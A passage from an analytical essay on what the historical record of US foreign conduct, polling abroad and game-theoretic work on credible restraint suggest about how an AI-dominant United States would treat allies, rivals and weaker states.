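Those who see continuity can cite a precedent for almost everything Trump has done. American forces seized Panama's ruler in 1990 to try him for drug offences. Nixon put a surcharge on allies' exports without consulting them, George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty, and Truman's government offered to buy Greenland in 1946. In their view, Trump's main change has been to drop the language of democracy and international law that earlier presidents used for similar acts.

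Still, that language had some practical effect. Bush spent months seeking votes at the United Nations before he invaded Iraq, which gave Chile and Mexico the chance to refuse him. In 2026 Trump sought no authorisation from the Security Council or Congress before attacking Venezuela or Iran. His threat to take an ally's territory was a more important change. Earlier presidents spied on allies, damaged their economies and limited their weapons, but none since 1945 had made such a threat. The aid cuts also ended much of what Washington had done for poor countries without expecting anything in return.

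The case for continuity is therefore strong for weaker non-allied states and weak for allies. The break came with a new president rather than a sudden growth in power, which makes it an example of the type shift problem. Biden had much the same lead in AI, but he sent Ukraine more than $65 billion in military aid and did not threaten Denmark.

AI policy changed less from Biden to Trump than the rest of American foreign policy did. Both presidents treated access to American AI as a privilege that Washington could grant and take away. Biden's administration sorted countries mainly by how far it trusted them, while Trump's put more weight on what they would pay or concede. Under both, a country that depended on American chips had little besides Washington's goodwill to protect its access.

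The countries that won concessions in these years had some means of hurting the United States. China could withhold rare earths, and Europe could threaten American exports. Cuba and Venezuela had no comparable leverage.

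## How other governments and publics have responded

If American leadership rests on consent, as Lundestad's "empire by invitation" implies, other countries should support it when they are free not to. The alliances governments join and the weapons they buy give some evidence of this support, and polls measure it among citizens. Behaviour is usually the better evidence, because governments, unlike survey respondents, have to live with the consequences of their choices.

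### The missing coalition

No group of major states formed a military alliance against the United States after 1991. Wohlforth argued that they didn't because matching American power would have been too burdensome. Figures that Ikenberry and colleagues collected for 2006 suggest this was true of only some countries.

The United States spent $529 billion on its armed forces that year, while China and Russia together spent $84 billion. Those two could not have matched it, whatever they thought of American intentions. Japan, Germany, France and Britain were much richer, and they spent between 1% and 2.7% of national income on defence, compared with 4.1% in the United States. At the American rate, the four together would have spent about $487 billion, nearly as much as the United States.

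The four allies would still have needed decades to build comparable forces, and each would have had to trust the other three. But they did not even begin, and governments that feared an American attack would hardly have kept defence spending so low. The absence of a coalition is therefore fairly good evidence that rich allies did not see the United States as a military threat. It is much weaker evidence of how China, Russia and weaker countries saw the United States, because they had no such option.

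China can now afford to spend more on its military. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China and Russia together spent about 46% as much on their militaries as the United States did in 2024, up from 16% in 2006. The two countries declared a partnership with "no limits" in February 2022 and hold joint exercises, but neither has promised to fight for the other.

### The dispute over soft balancing

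In 2005 the political scientists Robert Pape and T. V. Paul argued that other states had begun to resist the United States through what they called soft balancing, which means trying to delay or frustrate American policy without directly challenging American forces. A state might, for example, refuse access to its territory or use the rules of international institutions. Paul thought that major states chose soft methods because American power worried them but did not threaten their independence, and because they still needed American trade and protection. Pape blamed the Iraq war and the doctrine behind it for damaging America's reputation for benign intentions. He warned that military balancing might follow if Washington continued in the same way.

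Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied in the same issue of *International Security*. They argued that governments obstruct one another for many reasons, and that obstruction counts as balancing only if its purpose is to restrain American power. They found more ordinary motives in the main cases. Russia sold weapons to China largely because its arms factories had lost most of their customers at home. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, publicly opposed the Iraq war during a close election campaign, when most voters agreed with him.

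Brooks and Wohlforth were right that if a theory counts every refusal to cooperate as balancing, it can never be proved wrong. Motive matters less, though, to whether other countries consent. Germans may have opposed the Iraq war because they feared American power or because they thought the war itself was wrong, but either way their government withheld its support.

After the air war on Iran began in 2026, European countries declined to send their navies to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump said in April that he had considered leaving NATO, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). It is again unclear whether the Europeans wanted to restrain Washington or simply to stay out of a dangerous war they had not chosen. As in 2003, their refusal did not stop the war.

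### Why states join American alliances

NATO had 16 members in 1991 and has 32 now, and all the new members asked to join. A country might ask because it trusts the United States, because it fears a neighbour, or because staying out would be worse. One way to separate these motives is to look at what changed just before it asked.

For most of the post-Cold War period, only about a quarter of Finns wanted to join NATO. Within three months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, about three quarters did, and Finland and Sweden applied that May. Fear of Russia explains the timing, since the United States had not become much more trustworthy in those three months. Finns must still have had some trust in the United States, or its promise to defend them would have been worth little.

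The Philippines has asked American forces both to leave and to return. In 1991 its senate voted 12 to 11 against a treaty that would have extended the American lease on a large naval base. Washington accepted the refusal, much as it had with France in 1966, and the Americans left in 1992. In 2012 China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef that the Philippines also claims. Two years later, with a stronger neighbour now threatening it, the Philippines signed an agreement that let American forces use its bases.

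Pakistan is a better example of cooperation without much choice. After September 11, it dropped its support for Afghanistan's Taliban government and helped the American invasion. Its ruler, Pervez Musharraf, later said that an American official, Richard Armitage, had threatened to bomb Pakistan "back to the Stone Age". Armitage denied using those words, but Pakistan was certainly under heavy pressure, so it would be a mistake to count its cooperation as consent.

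### Surveys about the United States and China

Three large surveys measure opinion of both the United States and China. Gallup asks whether people approve of each country's leadership, and *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (Ray, Vigers and Ritter) reports its 2025 results. The Pew Research Center asks whether people have a favourable opinion of each country, and *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports its 2026 results. The Democracy Perception Index subtracts negative views of a country from positive ones. *Global democracy perception of US collapses* (Aris, 2026) reports the latest edition, and ScienceBlog (2025) reports China's 2025 score.

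| Survey | Fieldwork | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, median approval | 2025, over 130 countries | 39% in 2024, 31% in 2025 | 32% in 2024, 36% in 2025 |
| Pew, median favourable opinion | February to May 2026, in 20 countries polled every year | 54% in 2024, 36% in 2026 | 33% in 2024, 46% in 2026 |
| Democracy Perception Index, net score | March to April 2026, 85 countries | +22 in 2024, −16 in 2026 | +14 in 2025, +7 in 2026 |

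China leads in all three, mainly because opinion of the United States has fallen so far. China's own score on the index dropped over the past year. The index's country ratings rest on about 46,600 respondents, or roughly 550 per country, so small changes in a single country mean little. But three organisations using different questions are unlikely to have found the same large decline in opinion of the United States by chance.

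Approval of American leadership fell most steeply among allies. In NATO countries it dropped 14 points in 2025, to 21%, according to Gallup's *US Leadership Approval*, and Germany's 39-point fall was the largest in the world. Pew's full 2026 survey covered 36 countries and territories, 16 of them American allies if the Philippines is included. Allies now rate the United States lower than other countries do, with a median of 32% holding a favourable view, compared with 41% elsewhere. They are also much cooler toward China, with a median of 40% favourable, compared with 62% elsewhere.

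People in only six of the 36 places rated the United States clearly above China: Israel, Japan, India, South Korea, the Philippines and Poland. All six face a neighbour or regional enemy that many of their people fear, and for most of them it is China. This fits the explanation that fear of others sustains support for the United States. But such fear does not always make people like the United States. Sweden joined NATO because it feared Russia, yet only 19% of Swedes have a favourable view of the United States, compared with 27% for China.

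Pew also asked whether the United States was a reliable partner, a question more relevant to allies. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2022 and 2026 the share who thought so fell from 83% to 35% in Canada, from 83% to 39% in Germany and from 85% to 57% in Poland. In Hungary it rose slightly, to 65%.

In 17 middle-income countries, most of them outside American alliances, a median of 75% said the United States interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 45% for China. Even so, 49% called the United States a reliable partner to their own country, compared with 69% for China. Some people evidently see the United States as both interfering and useful.

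The Democracy Perception Index tested consent more directly by asking whether the United States should have military bases in the respondent's country. More people said no than yes in 86 of the 97 places surveyed. Only Puerto Rico, Poland, Israel and South Korea were clearly in favour, and Japan, which hosts more American troops than any other country, was evenly divided. The question was hypothetical for most respondents, since the United States has no plans for a base in their country. People also often reject foreign troops of any nationality.

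Many Australians value their country's alliance with the United States but do not trust the United States to act responsibly. The share who did trust it fell from 56% in 2024 to 31% in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *2026 Report* (2026). In the institute's 2025 poll, when trust stood at 36%, 80% still called the alliance important for Australia's security.

### Opinion on who should lead in AI

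Pollsters have apparently not asked people across many countries which country they would like to lead in AI. The nearest question, from Pew's survey of 25 countries in early 2025, was whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. The answers closely followed people's general opinion of each power, so trust in the United States has probably fallen since then, and its lead over China may have disappeared.

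A 2026 poll by the consultancy Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries which country was ahead in AI. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports "a clear majority" for China in 11 of them. In Canada and Mexico, China was the most common answer but fell short of a majority. Futurism gives 40% for China and 27% for the United States in Canada, and 49% and 36% in Mexico. These answers don't show that people want China to be ahead. When asked whose AI models they trusted, respondents put their own country's first, then Japan's, with America's just behind, while opinion on China was divided.

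More than three quarters of respondents thought it important to keep their data inside their own country, but most of those who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Foreign use of American AI should not be mistaken for support for American leadership, just as Pakistan's help in 2001 should not have been mistaken for approval.

### National AI capacity

Many governments are trying to reduce their dependence on foreign AI. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. It proposes measuring this partly by the share of a country's AI computing power that comes from its own resources. The paper compares AI with combat aircraft, where a country that can buy fighters but cannot build them will always rely on a foreign supplier.

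In February 2025 the European Union announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for a few very large data centres. Japan promised more than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) in support for chips and AI by 2030. South Korea chose five teams in 2025 to build national models and gave them access to advanced chips. Canada and India have smaller programmes of roughly C$2 billion and $1.25 billion. For comparison, Microsoft alone expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025.

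Some of these plans, including Japan's, Canada's and India's, began before Trump returned to office, so they cannot all be reactions to him. Governments also want the jobs and tax revenue that AI companies bring, and models that work well in their own languages. The new data centres would protect a country if an American company switched off its service, but most will use American-designed chips, and the US government could still refuse to license further shipments.

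The danger of losing a service is real. After the Trump administration sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in February 2025, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. Later that year the court decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German alternative.

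### Defence and trade

European governments have taken similar steps in defence. In 2025 the European Union set up a €150 billion loan fund for weapons. At least 65% of the value of the weapons' components must normally come from Europe or Ukraine. Canada negotiated access to the fund. NATO members also agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5% of national income by 2035. Trump had demanded this, so the pledge could be a sign of loyalty, but the forces it pays for would also be useful if the Americans left.

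Denmark, whose territory Trump wanted, hedged by buying both European and American weapons. In September 2025 it chose a French-Italian air defence system over the American Patriot, and Danish officials cited price and faster delivery. A month later it ordered 16 more American F-35 fighters, which need American parts and software to keep flying. European companies sell no aircraft of the same kind, so a complete break with American suppliers would have left Denmark weaker against Russia.

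Canada turned partly to China. In January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed to admit some Chinese electric cars at a low tariff in return for better access for Canadian farm products. Days later he urged middle-sized powers to act together instead of bargaining separately with stronger ones. Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if the deal went ahead. Hedging against the United States can therefore provoke the pressure a country hopes to escape. Canada is badly placed to resist that pressure because it sends about three quarters of its exports to the United States.

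### Opinion as a measure of conduct

Foreign approval of American leadership changes quickly when the president does. Gallup's median approval rating was 49% in 2009, Barack Obama's first year, and 30% in the first and last years of Trump's first term. Recent news also affects the results. Pew found signs that attitudes toward the United States worsened in some countries as the Iran war continued during its fieldwork, while Gallup's 2025 figures predate that war. A new president could probably restore much of the lost approval within a year or two, but governments would still own the data centres and weapons they had bought in the meantime.

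High approval abroad does not mean Washington is treating other countries well. Obama was widely popular overseas despite his drone strikes. In Pew's 2026 survey, 65% of Kenyans approved of Trump's handling of humanitarian aid, although his government had closed USAID, on which many Kenyan clinics relied. Pew did not ask whether respondents knew about the cuts.

People in the same country can also see an American policy quite differently. In late 2025 Trump accused Nigeria's government of failing to protect Christians, and American forces struck Islamist fighters there. In 2026, 82% of Nigerian Christians viewed the United States favourably, while the share among Muslims fell from 73% to 36% in a year.

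China's higher ratings are no better a guide to how it would use a lead in AI. People in Latin America or the Middle East have experienced decades of American intervention and almost no Chinese military power. They may be right that China has interfered less, but it has also had far less ability to interfere.

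## What the record predicts for an AI-dominant United States

People who want the United States to win the AI race usually explain at length what China would do if it won, but say much less about what the United States would do to other countries.

### Arguments for an American lead

Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the technological lead American-led forces had over Iraq in 1991. Situational Awareness puts the deaths in that war at 292 for the coalition and 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. He thinks a leader in AI could also destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He expects a dictator with such power could rule indefinitely, because robot soldiers and police would never rebel. He doubts a treaty could prevent this, since whoever cheated might win within months.

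He trusts free societies because they can find and correct their mistakes, and he does not claim that American values are correct. He admits that anyone would struggle to resist using this much power, and he hopes that the constitutional system the American founders designed will restrain it. Americans can defend that system with votes and lawsuits, but Guatemalans in 1954 and Iraqis in 2003 could not. His Gulf War example shows what a better-armed country can do, but not what it will choose to do. With a similar advantage over the same enemy, the United States stopped short of Baghdad in 1991 and occupied it in 2003.

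In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious danger and democracies with advanced AI as the second. He would arm democracies only "carefully and within limits", because AI takes so few people to operate that a government could evade the usual safeguards against abuse. But he mainly describes democracies abusing their own citizens.

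According to The Decoder, Amodei also supports using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Aschenbrenner would promise those autocracies that America would not interfere in their affairs. Two of the best-known advocates of a lead for democracies therefore disagree about what a defeated rival should expect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked companies to slow AI's improvement so that safety work could keep up, but without giving up the American lead. President Trump opposes slowing down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026).

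Some supporters of an American lead worry about the very distant future. They accept that life in a world run by China might be comfortable, and that a government nobody could overthrow might even relax some of its controls. But they fear that a few people would hold power permanently and that a society without open argument would stop correcting its moral errors. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's culture but is a lively democracy, which suggests that the problem is China's system of government, not its culture. This is a serious reason to care which country leads, but it gives people outside the United States a reason to prefer an American lead only if Washington leaves them free to argue and govern themselves.

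### Arguments against it

In Nonzero, Wright judges countries by how they treat other countries and sets aside how they govern their own people. By that standard, he thinks China looks less dangerous because it has not launched a military assault on a sovereign nation since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

Others reject the race itself. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy of winning through a coalition of democracies fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without really demonstrating it. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter, and why anyone should assume the United States could control an AI strong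 enough to outweigh them. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes that a body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition should certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

Bauschard's last objection limits what the historical record can be used to predict. If no government can control advanced AI systems, past American conduct provides very little evidence of what those systems would do. The predictions below assume that Washington can control its AI.

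### China's record since 1979

Wright's claim about China is not quite true. In 1984 Chinese troops captured several hills along the Vietnamese border, and the two armies fought over them for about five years. By Vietnamese accounts, about 4,000 Vietnamese died on the worst front. In March 1988 the Chinese navy killed 64 Vietnamese at Johnson South Reef in the Spratly Islands and took the reef. China also armed the Khmer Rouge through the 1980s as they tried to regain power in Cambodia.

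Later clashes were smaller. In 1995 China occupied Mischief Reef, which the Philippines claims, and in 1995 and 1996 it fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Himalayas, and at least 20 Indians and four Chinese died. In June 2024 Chinese coast guards carrying knives and axes confronted Filipino sailors at Second Thomas Shoal, and one sailor lost a thumb.

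These clashes contradict Wright's wording, but they don't reverse his comparison. Together they probably killed several thousand people, while the Iraq war alone killed 150,000 or more by most estimates. But his starting date favours China. Starting in 1950 would add China's intervention in Korea, its 1962 war with India and its invasion of Vietnam.

China was much poorer when it fought those earlier wars than it is now, which makes it harder to explain its later peacefulness by weakness. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, the new leadership under Deng Xiaoping wanted trade and, after the Vietnam war, mostly calm borders, which suggests that the change of leaders mattered at least as much as power. *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008), by the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, counts 23 Chinese territorial disputes since 1949 and finds that Beijing offered compromises in 17 and used force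 in six. China tended to compromise when it faced trouble at home, and to fight when its position in a dispute was getting worse. A dominant China would have less of that reason to fight, but also less reason to compromise.

China's limited military reach still explains part of the difference. It opened its first overseas military base, in Djibouti, only in 2017, so for most of this period it could not have fought a war like the one in Iraq. It has become more forceful in the South China Sea, where its power has grown most. It built artificial islands there from 2013 and rejected a 2016 international ruling against its claims. It has never ruled out force against Taiwan. It also uses economic pressure much as the United States does. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, China cut off much of its imports of Australian barley, wine and coal.

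Wright's comparison is a good reason to doubt that the United States is obviously the safer winner. It is weak evidence that China would be gentler, because China has never had the opportunities that the United States had after 1991. Anyone who distrusts American promises because power might change American behaviour should also distrust Chinese restraint for the same reason.

### The power shift and type shift problems

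Even if the United States intended to behave well, it would have to convince its rivals of this before it gained a decisive strategic advantage, because a frightened rival might attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how Washington could credibly promise never to "trample" another country, meaning to use such an advantage to threaten its survival. Patell and Guest are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, but they point out that a rival could start a war just because it feared one.

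Independent AI companies would not necessarily reduce that fear. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as an extension of American state power.

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to a convincing promise. In the power shift problem, a penalty that seems large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. In the type shift problem, a rival could believe everything the current president says and still worry about the next one, or about how new power would change what the current one wants.

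They discuss only threats to a rival's survival, so a United States that kept every promise they consider could still pressure its allies and overthrow weak governments.

### Why expensive gestures do not help

Patell and Guest analyse these promises with a simple game. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. The United States sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the United States gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Each side loses c if there is a war. Using the advantage is worth V to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one.

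The United States could try to signal restraint with a sunk cost, which it would pay immediately and never recover, whatever it did later. Such a payment would not reveal its intentions here, although it can in many disputes, where only a sincere government would pay. Suppose that the rival will attack unless it sees the signal, that war would cost the United States 10 (c), and that an aggressive United States would gain 50 (V) if it avoided the war. A restrained United States would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 60. Any cost high enough to deter an aggressive government would also deter a restrained one. A rival that sees the payment therefore cannot tell which kind of government it faces, and a bigger prize makes an aggressive government even more willing to pay.

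Regular future payments that the United States owes regardless of its behaviour, which Patell and Guest call installment costs, fail for the same reason.

Tying hands is more promising, because the United States faces a penalty only if it breaks its promise. If the penalty is at least V, which is 50 in the example, even an aggressive government will keep the promise. The usual penalties are angry voters and lost trust abroad. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when the country gained from it, and George W. Bush's re-election in 2004 supports their view. A country with a decisive advantage would also need foreign trust less. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because the United States would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have prospered as an admired leader, but that it is probably too small to prevent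 a breach on its own.

### Why uncertainty helps

A rival must also consider the chance p that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gains the advantage. If the harm to the rival would be 40 from being trampled and 10 from war, it should hold back only while p is no more than 10/40, or 25%.

That calculation assumes that the United States will certainly get the advantage. Suppose instead that the rival sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60% chance that the United States gets it first. The United States then has a 30% chance of ever having the option, and the rival should hold back as long as p is below about 83%. This is why Patell and Guest think restraint could be useful in realistic conditions, even though it would probably fail in the hardest case. A modest amount of reassurance may be enough to keep a doubtful rival from attacking, and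 it may not have to last forever, because the rival might expect to catch up.

The argument works best for governments that weigh probabilities calmly. Washington acted on thin evidence about Iranian communism in 1953 and Iraqi weapons in 2003, and officials in Beijing or Moscow could be just as inclined to assume the worst. In a discouraging early sign, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's proposal to slow AI as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

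### Laws, model specifications and escrow

Congress could strengthen an American promise by requiring presidents to consult it before a first strike, but Patell and Guest warn that the wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill would have covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI-led attack might use no soldiers and finish in a day, so similar wording might not cover it. Patell and Guest would also tighten the rules on covert action, which let presidents tell only eight members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances. This would help weaker states as well as rivals, because presidents started fewer covert operations when Congress was paying attention.

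Another option is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI systems to behave. The government could not use AI to attack another state's sovereignty if every powerful American system reliably refused to help. But developers can't yet make models follow such rules reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. A rival would also need proof that the United States had no secret system without the rule, and that the approved systems would not help build a successor without it. Even an ordinary research model might invent technology that soldiers could use without its help.

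A sovereignty clause might still do some good, because a public commitment is embarrassing to remove. But the Pentagon would probably resist it, since it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over much narrower limits. The clause would also need to define sovereignty clearly, because the administration called its seizure of Venezuela's president an arrest, and a model might classify it the same way.

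Escrow would give the United States a material reason to keep its promises. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and that the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. American companies are already putting chips in the Gulf states, but governments that depend on American protection could not convincingly threaten to seize them. The diffusion rule of 2025 would have worked against escrow by requiring approved companies to keep at least half of their controlled chips at home.

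The most speculative proposals are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and systems that would automatically disable American assets if the United States struck first. Patell and Guest cite a partial precedent, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But those sanctions could punish only Iran, so the United States faced no automatic penalty when it left the agreement in 2018. Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that Washington would accept mechanisms like these today.

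All of these measures have to be in place before the United States gains its advantage. Aschenbrenner would make his offer to China once an American victory was clear, when China would have the least power to enforce it. A good reputation might make such a promise more believable, but Washington's is mixed. In December 2003 Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and its relations with the United States improved. In 2011 American and allied aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. The UN had authorised force to protect civilians he was threatening, and nobody had promised to protect him from such an intervention. Other governments could still conclude that he would have been safer with nuclear weapons.

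### Disposition or constraint

How well the record predicts future conduct depends on why the United States held back when it did. It may have been disposed to restrain itself even when nobody could hurt it, or it may have held back only because of the likely consequences. A calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how much the years after 1991 should change someone's mind.

Start with even odds between disposition and constraint. Suppose that more frequent use of force after the Soviet collapse had a probability of 0.3 if disposition was the main cause of earlier restraint, and 0.7 if constraint was. By Bayes' rule, the probability of constraint given the rise is

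(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.70.

So the rise in interventions moves a neutral observer from 50% to 70%. Other inputs give quite different answers.

| Starting chance of constraint | Chance of a rise, given disposition | Chance of a rise, given constraint | Resulting chance of constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 70% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 37% |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 90% |
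| 50% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% |

The fourth row is for readers who think guided weapons would have made interventions more frequent in any case. That view is reasonable, so 70% is probably closer to the top of a sensible range than to the middle.

The calculation should also include favourable evidence. Suppose that a programme as generous as PEPFAR, undertaken with no rival to compete against, had a probability of 0.6 under disposition and 0.3 under constraint. Including it would lower the probability of constraint from 70% to 54%.

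Not every episode is independent evidence. The withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, the law against the International Criminal Court and the invasion of Iraq all happened under George W. Bush within two years. If each had a probability of 0.7 under the constraint explanation and 0.3 otherwise, treating them as independent would raise the probability of that explanation from 50% to 93%, but much of that increase would come from counting one president's influence three times.

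A forecast also needs an estimate of how likely serious abuse would be under each explanation. Suppose the United States would seriously abuse a decisive advantage with 60% probability if constraint explains its past restraint, and with 10% probability if disposition does. The 70% estimate for constraint then gives a 45% chance of serious abuse. Using 37% instead gives 28%, and using 90% gives 55%. These numbers are too imprecise to rely on, but even the lowest is a large risk of something that other countries might be unable to reverse.

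### Predictions for the three groups

The answer also differs by country, because the rise in interventions after 1991 mostly affected weaker non-allied states. The predictions below therefore treat the three groups of countries separately and consider three sizes of AI lead. With a modest lead, the United States can deny others valuable technology, much as it does now. With a large lead, it has far more economic or military power than any other state, but nuclear-armed rivals can still retaliate. With a decisive strategic advantage, it can prevent even those rivals from retaliating.

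High confidence means a probability of at least 80%, medium means 60% to 80%, and low means little better than a guess. The ratings are judgements about the evidence in the record, and they don't come from the calculation above.

| Group and lead | Prediction | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies, modest | Continued protection, harder bargaining over trade and technology, no attack | High | Alliances since 1949, recent trade deals |
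| Allies, large | Protection in return for dependence, with limits on allies' own strongest AI | Medium | Nuclear limits on West Germany and South Korea |
| Allies, decisive | No conquest, but terms that vary greatly with the president | Low | France in 1966, Suez, Greenland |
| Rivals, modest | Technology controls and bargaining, no direct attack | High | Cold War deterrence, chip controls, the 2025 truce |
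| Rivals, large | Efforts to preserve the lead, and resistance to treaties that would limit it | Medium | Baruch Plan, ABM withdrawal |
| Rivals, decisive | Demands for inspection and disarmament, backed by threats | Low | Postwar Germany and Japan, Iraq after 1991 |
| Weaker non-allied states, modest | Sanctions, covert action and some attacks on governments that resist | High | Interventions since 1947, recent conduct |
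| Weaker non-allied states, large | More frequent coercion, with few American deaths | Medium | The rise after 1991, guided weapons and drones |
| Weaker non-allied states, decisive | Fewer wars, because most governments give way to threats | Low | Guatemala in 1954, Monteiro's theory |

Allies are safest while Washington needs something from them, such as chips, bases or customers. A large AI lead could reduce several of these needs at once, for example if American factories could make the most advanced chips. Allies should therefore expect worse terms before they need to fear force, and it would be wise for them to negotiate guarantees while they still have something to offer.

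Trump backed down in the Greenland dispute after share prices fell and Europe prepared to retaliate. European retaliation would matter less to a much richer United States, but American investors could still lose money from a quarrel with Europe, and they would still have influence in Washington. This is one reason to think the United States would remain unlikely to conquer an ally even with a decisive advantage. Confidence in this prediction is low because one president has already threatened to do so with a much smaller advantage.

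For rivals, a large American lead may be more dangerous than a modest or decisive one. A country that is falling behind still has weapons and a growing reason to use them, while Washington has less reason to accept limits. The 1990s show that hostility is not inevitable. The United States paid to secure and dismantle many of Russia's nuclear weapons and helped China grow by supporting its entry into the World Trade Organization, though it also expanded NATO over Russian objections. Washington was generous to rivals it did not expect to catch up soon, and it became much stricter with China once China began catching up.

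No past case closely resembles a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. The occupations of Germany and Japan are the most hopeful comparison. In 1945 the United States had almost complete power over Japan and large parts of Germany, which had recently been its enemies. It helped establish elected governments and paid for part of their recovery. Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952, and West Germany regained most of its sovereignty in 1955. But the United States wanted both countries as allies against the Soviet Union, and it kept control of Okinawa until 1972.

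Iraq after 1991 is a much less hopeful precedent. It destroyed its banned weapons but obstructed inspectors and hid what it had done, and after twelve years of sanctions the United States invaded. A defeated rival might comply with most American demands and still be unable to prove it. The German and Japanese cases suggest that such a rival would do better if the United States needed it for something.

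The evidence is most consistent for weaker states that are not American allies. Washington intervened against them whether or not it faced a superpower rival, under presidents of both parties. A larger lead would let it carry out covert operations, sanctions and air strikes with less money and fewer American deaths. Most of these countries would still avoid attack because they would do what Washington asked.

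These countries could also gain a great deal. The United States has often shared civilian technology widely, and AI could make new medicines cheap to develop and distribute. PEPFAR suggests that some presidents would use AI that way, though the 2025 cuts suggest that a successor might stop.

### One country is a small sample

All of these predictions rely on one country's history. The hundreds of interventions over seventy-five years involved the same institutions and many of the same officials. This is less of a problem for judging American habits than for judging how dominance affects states in general, and evidence from another country is useful for the second question.

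Nineteenth-century Britain, which led the world in industry and naval power, offers a rough comparison. From 1839 to 1842 it fought China in a war that began over the opium trade, won with a fleet that included steam-powered gunboats, and took Hong Kong. It also used its navy to suppress the Atlantic slave trade, at considerable cost, and opened its market to foreign grain in 1846. It generally dealt much more carefully with strong European states than with weak ones elsewhere, so its conduct varied with the other country's strength, much as American conduct has. Two cases are a small sample, especially since the two countries share a language and many political ideas.

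### Different leaders

A reasonable objection is that a forecast for "the United States" means little when so much depends on who is president. Truman refused to approve a coup in Iran, and Eisenhower later approved one. The United States had a similar lead in AI under Biden and Trump, but the two presidents treated Denmark very differently.

That is a good reason for low confidence about any one administration, but it is not reassuring about a lead that lasts for decades. Suppose each president independently has a 20% chance of being willing to abuse a decisive advantage. The chance that at least one of five presidents would be willing is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The real chances are not independent, and Congress or the courts might stop a willing president. But good presidents cannot firmly bind their successors, and a decisive advantage might let one bad president do permanent damage.

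Other countries should therefore care more about what an American president can do than about whether they like the current one. Laws and shared control that survive an election would be worth more to them than a friendly administration.

### Abundance and the motives for coercion

AI might make the United States so rich that it would have little reason to fight over oil or markets. Patell and Guest also note that the United States could use AI to outgrow its adversaries without ruling them.

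Greater wealth might weaken greed as a motive, but greed explains only part of the record. The United States was already the richest country in the world when it acted against Arbenz and Allende, mainly because it feared communism and the example their governments might set. The main public justification for attacking Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025 was fear of weapons. Wealth would do little to remove these motives.

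Advanced AI could even give Washington more to fear. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make weapons of mass destruction cheaper, and he worries that North Korea could use it to develop biological weapons. If he is right, a dominant United States would have a defensive reason to inspect laboratories and data centres worldwide and to threaten governments that refused. Some of that might be necessary, but officials could use the same reason to justify intervening in almost any country, based on predictions that outsiders could not check.

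Abundance would also make generosity to other countries cheaper, but cost has not been the main obstacle. Foreign aid was only about 1% of the federal budget when the government closed USAID in 2025.
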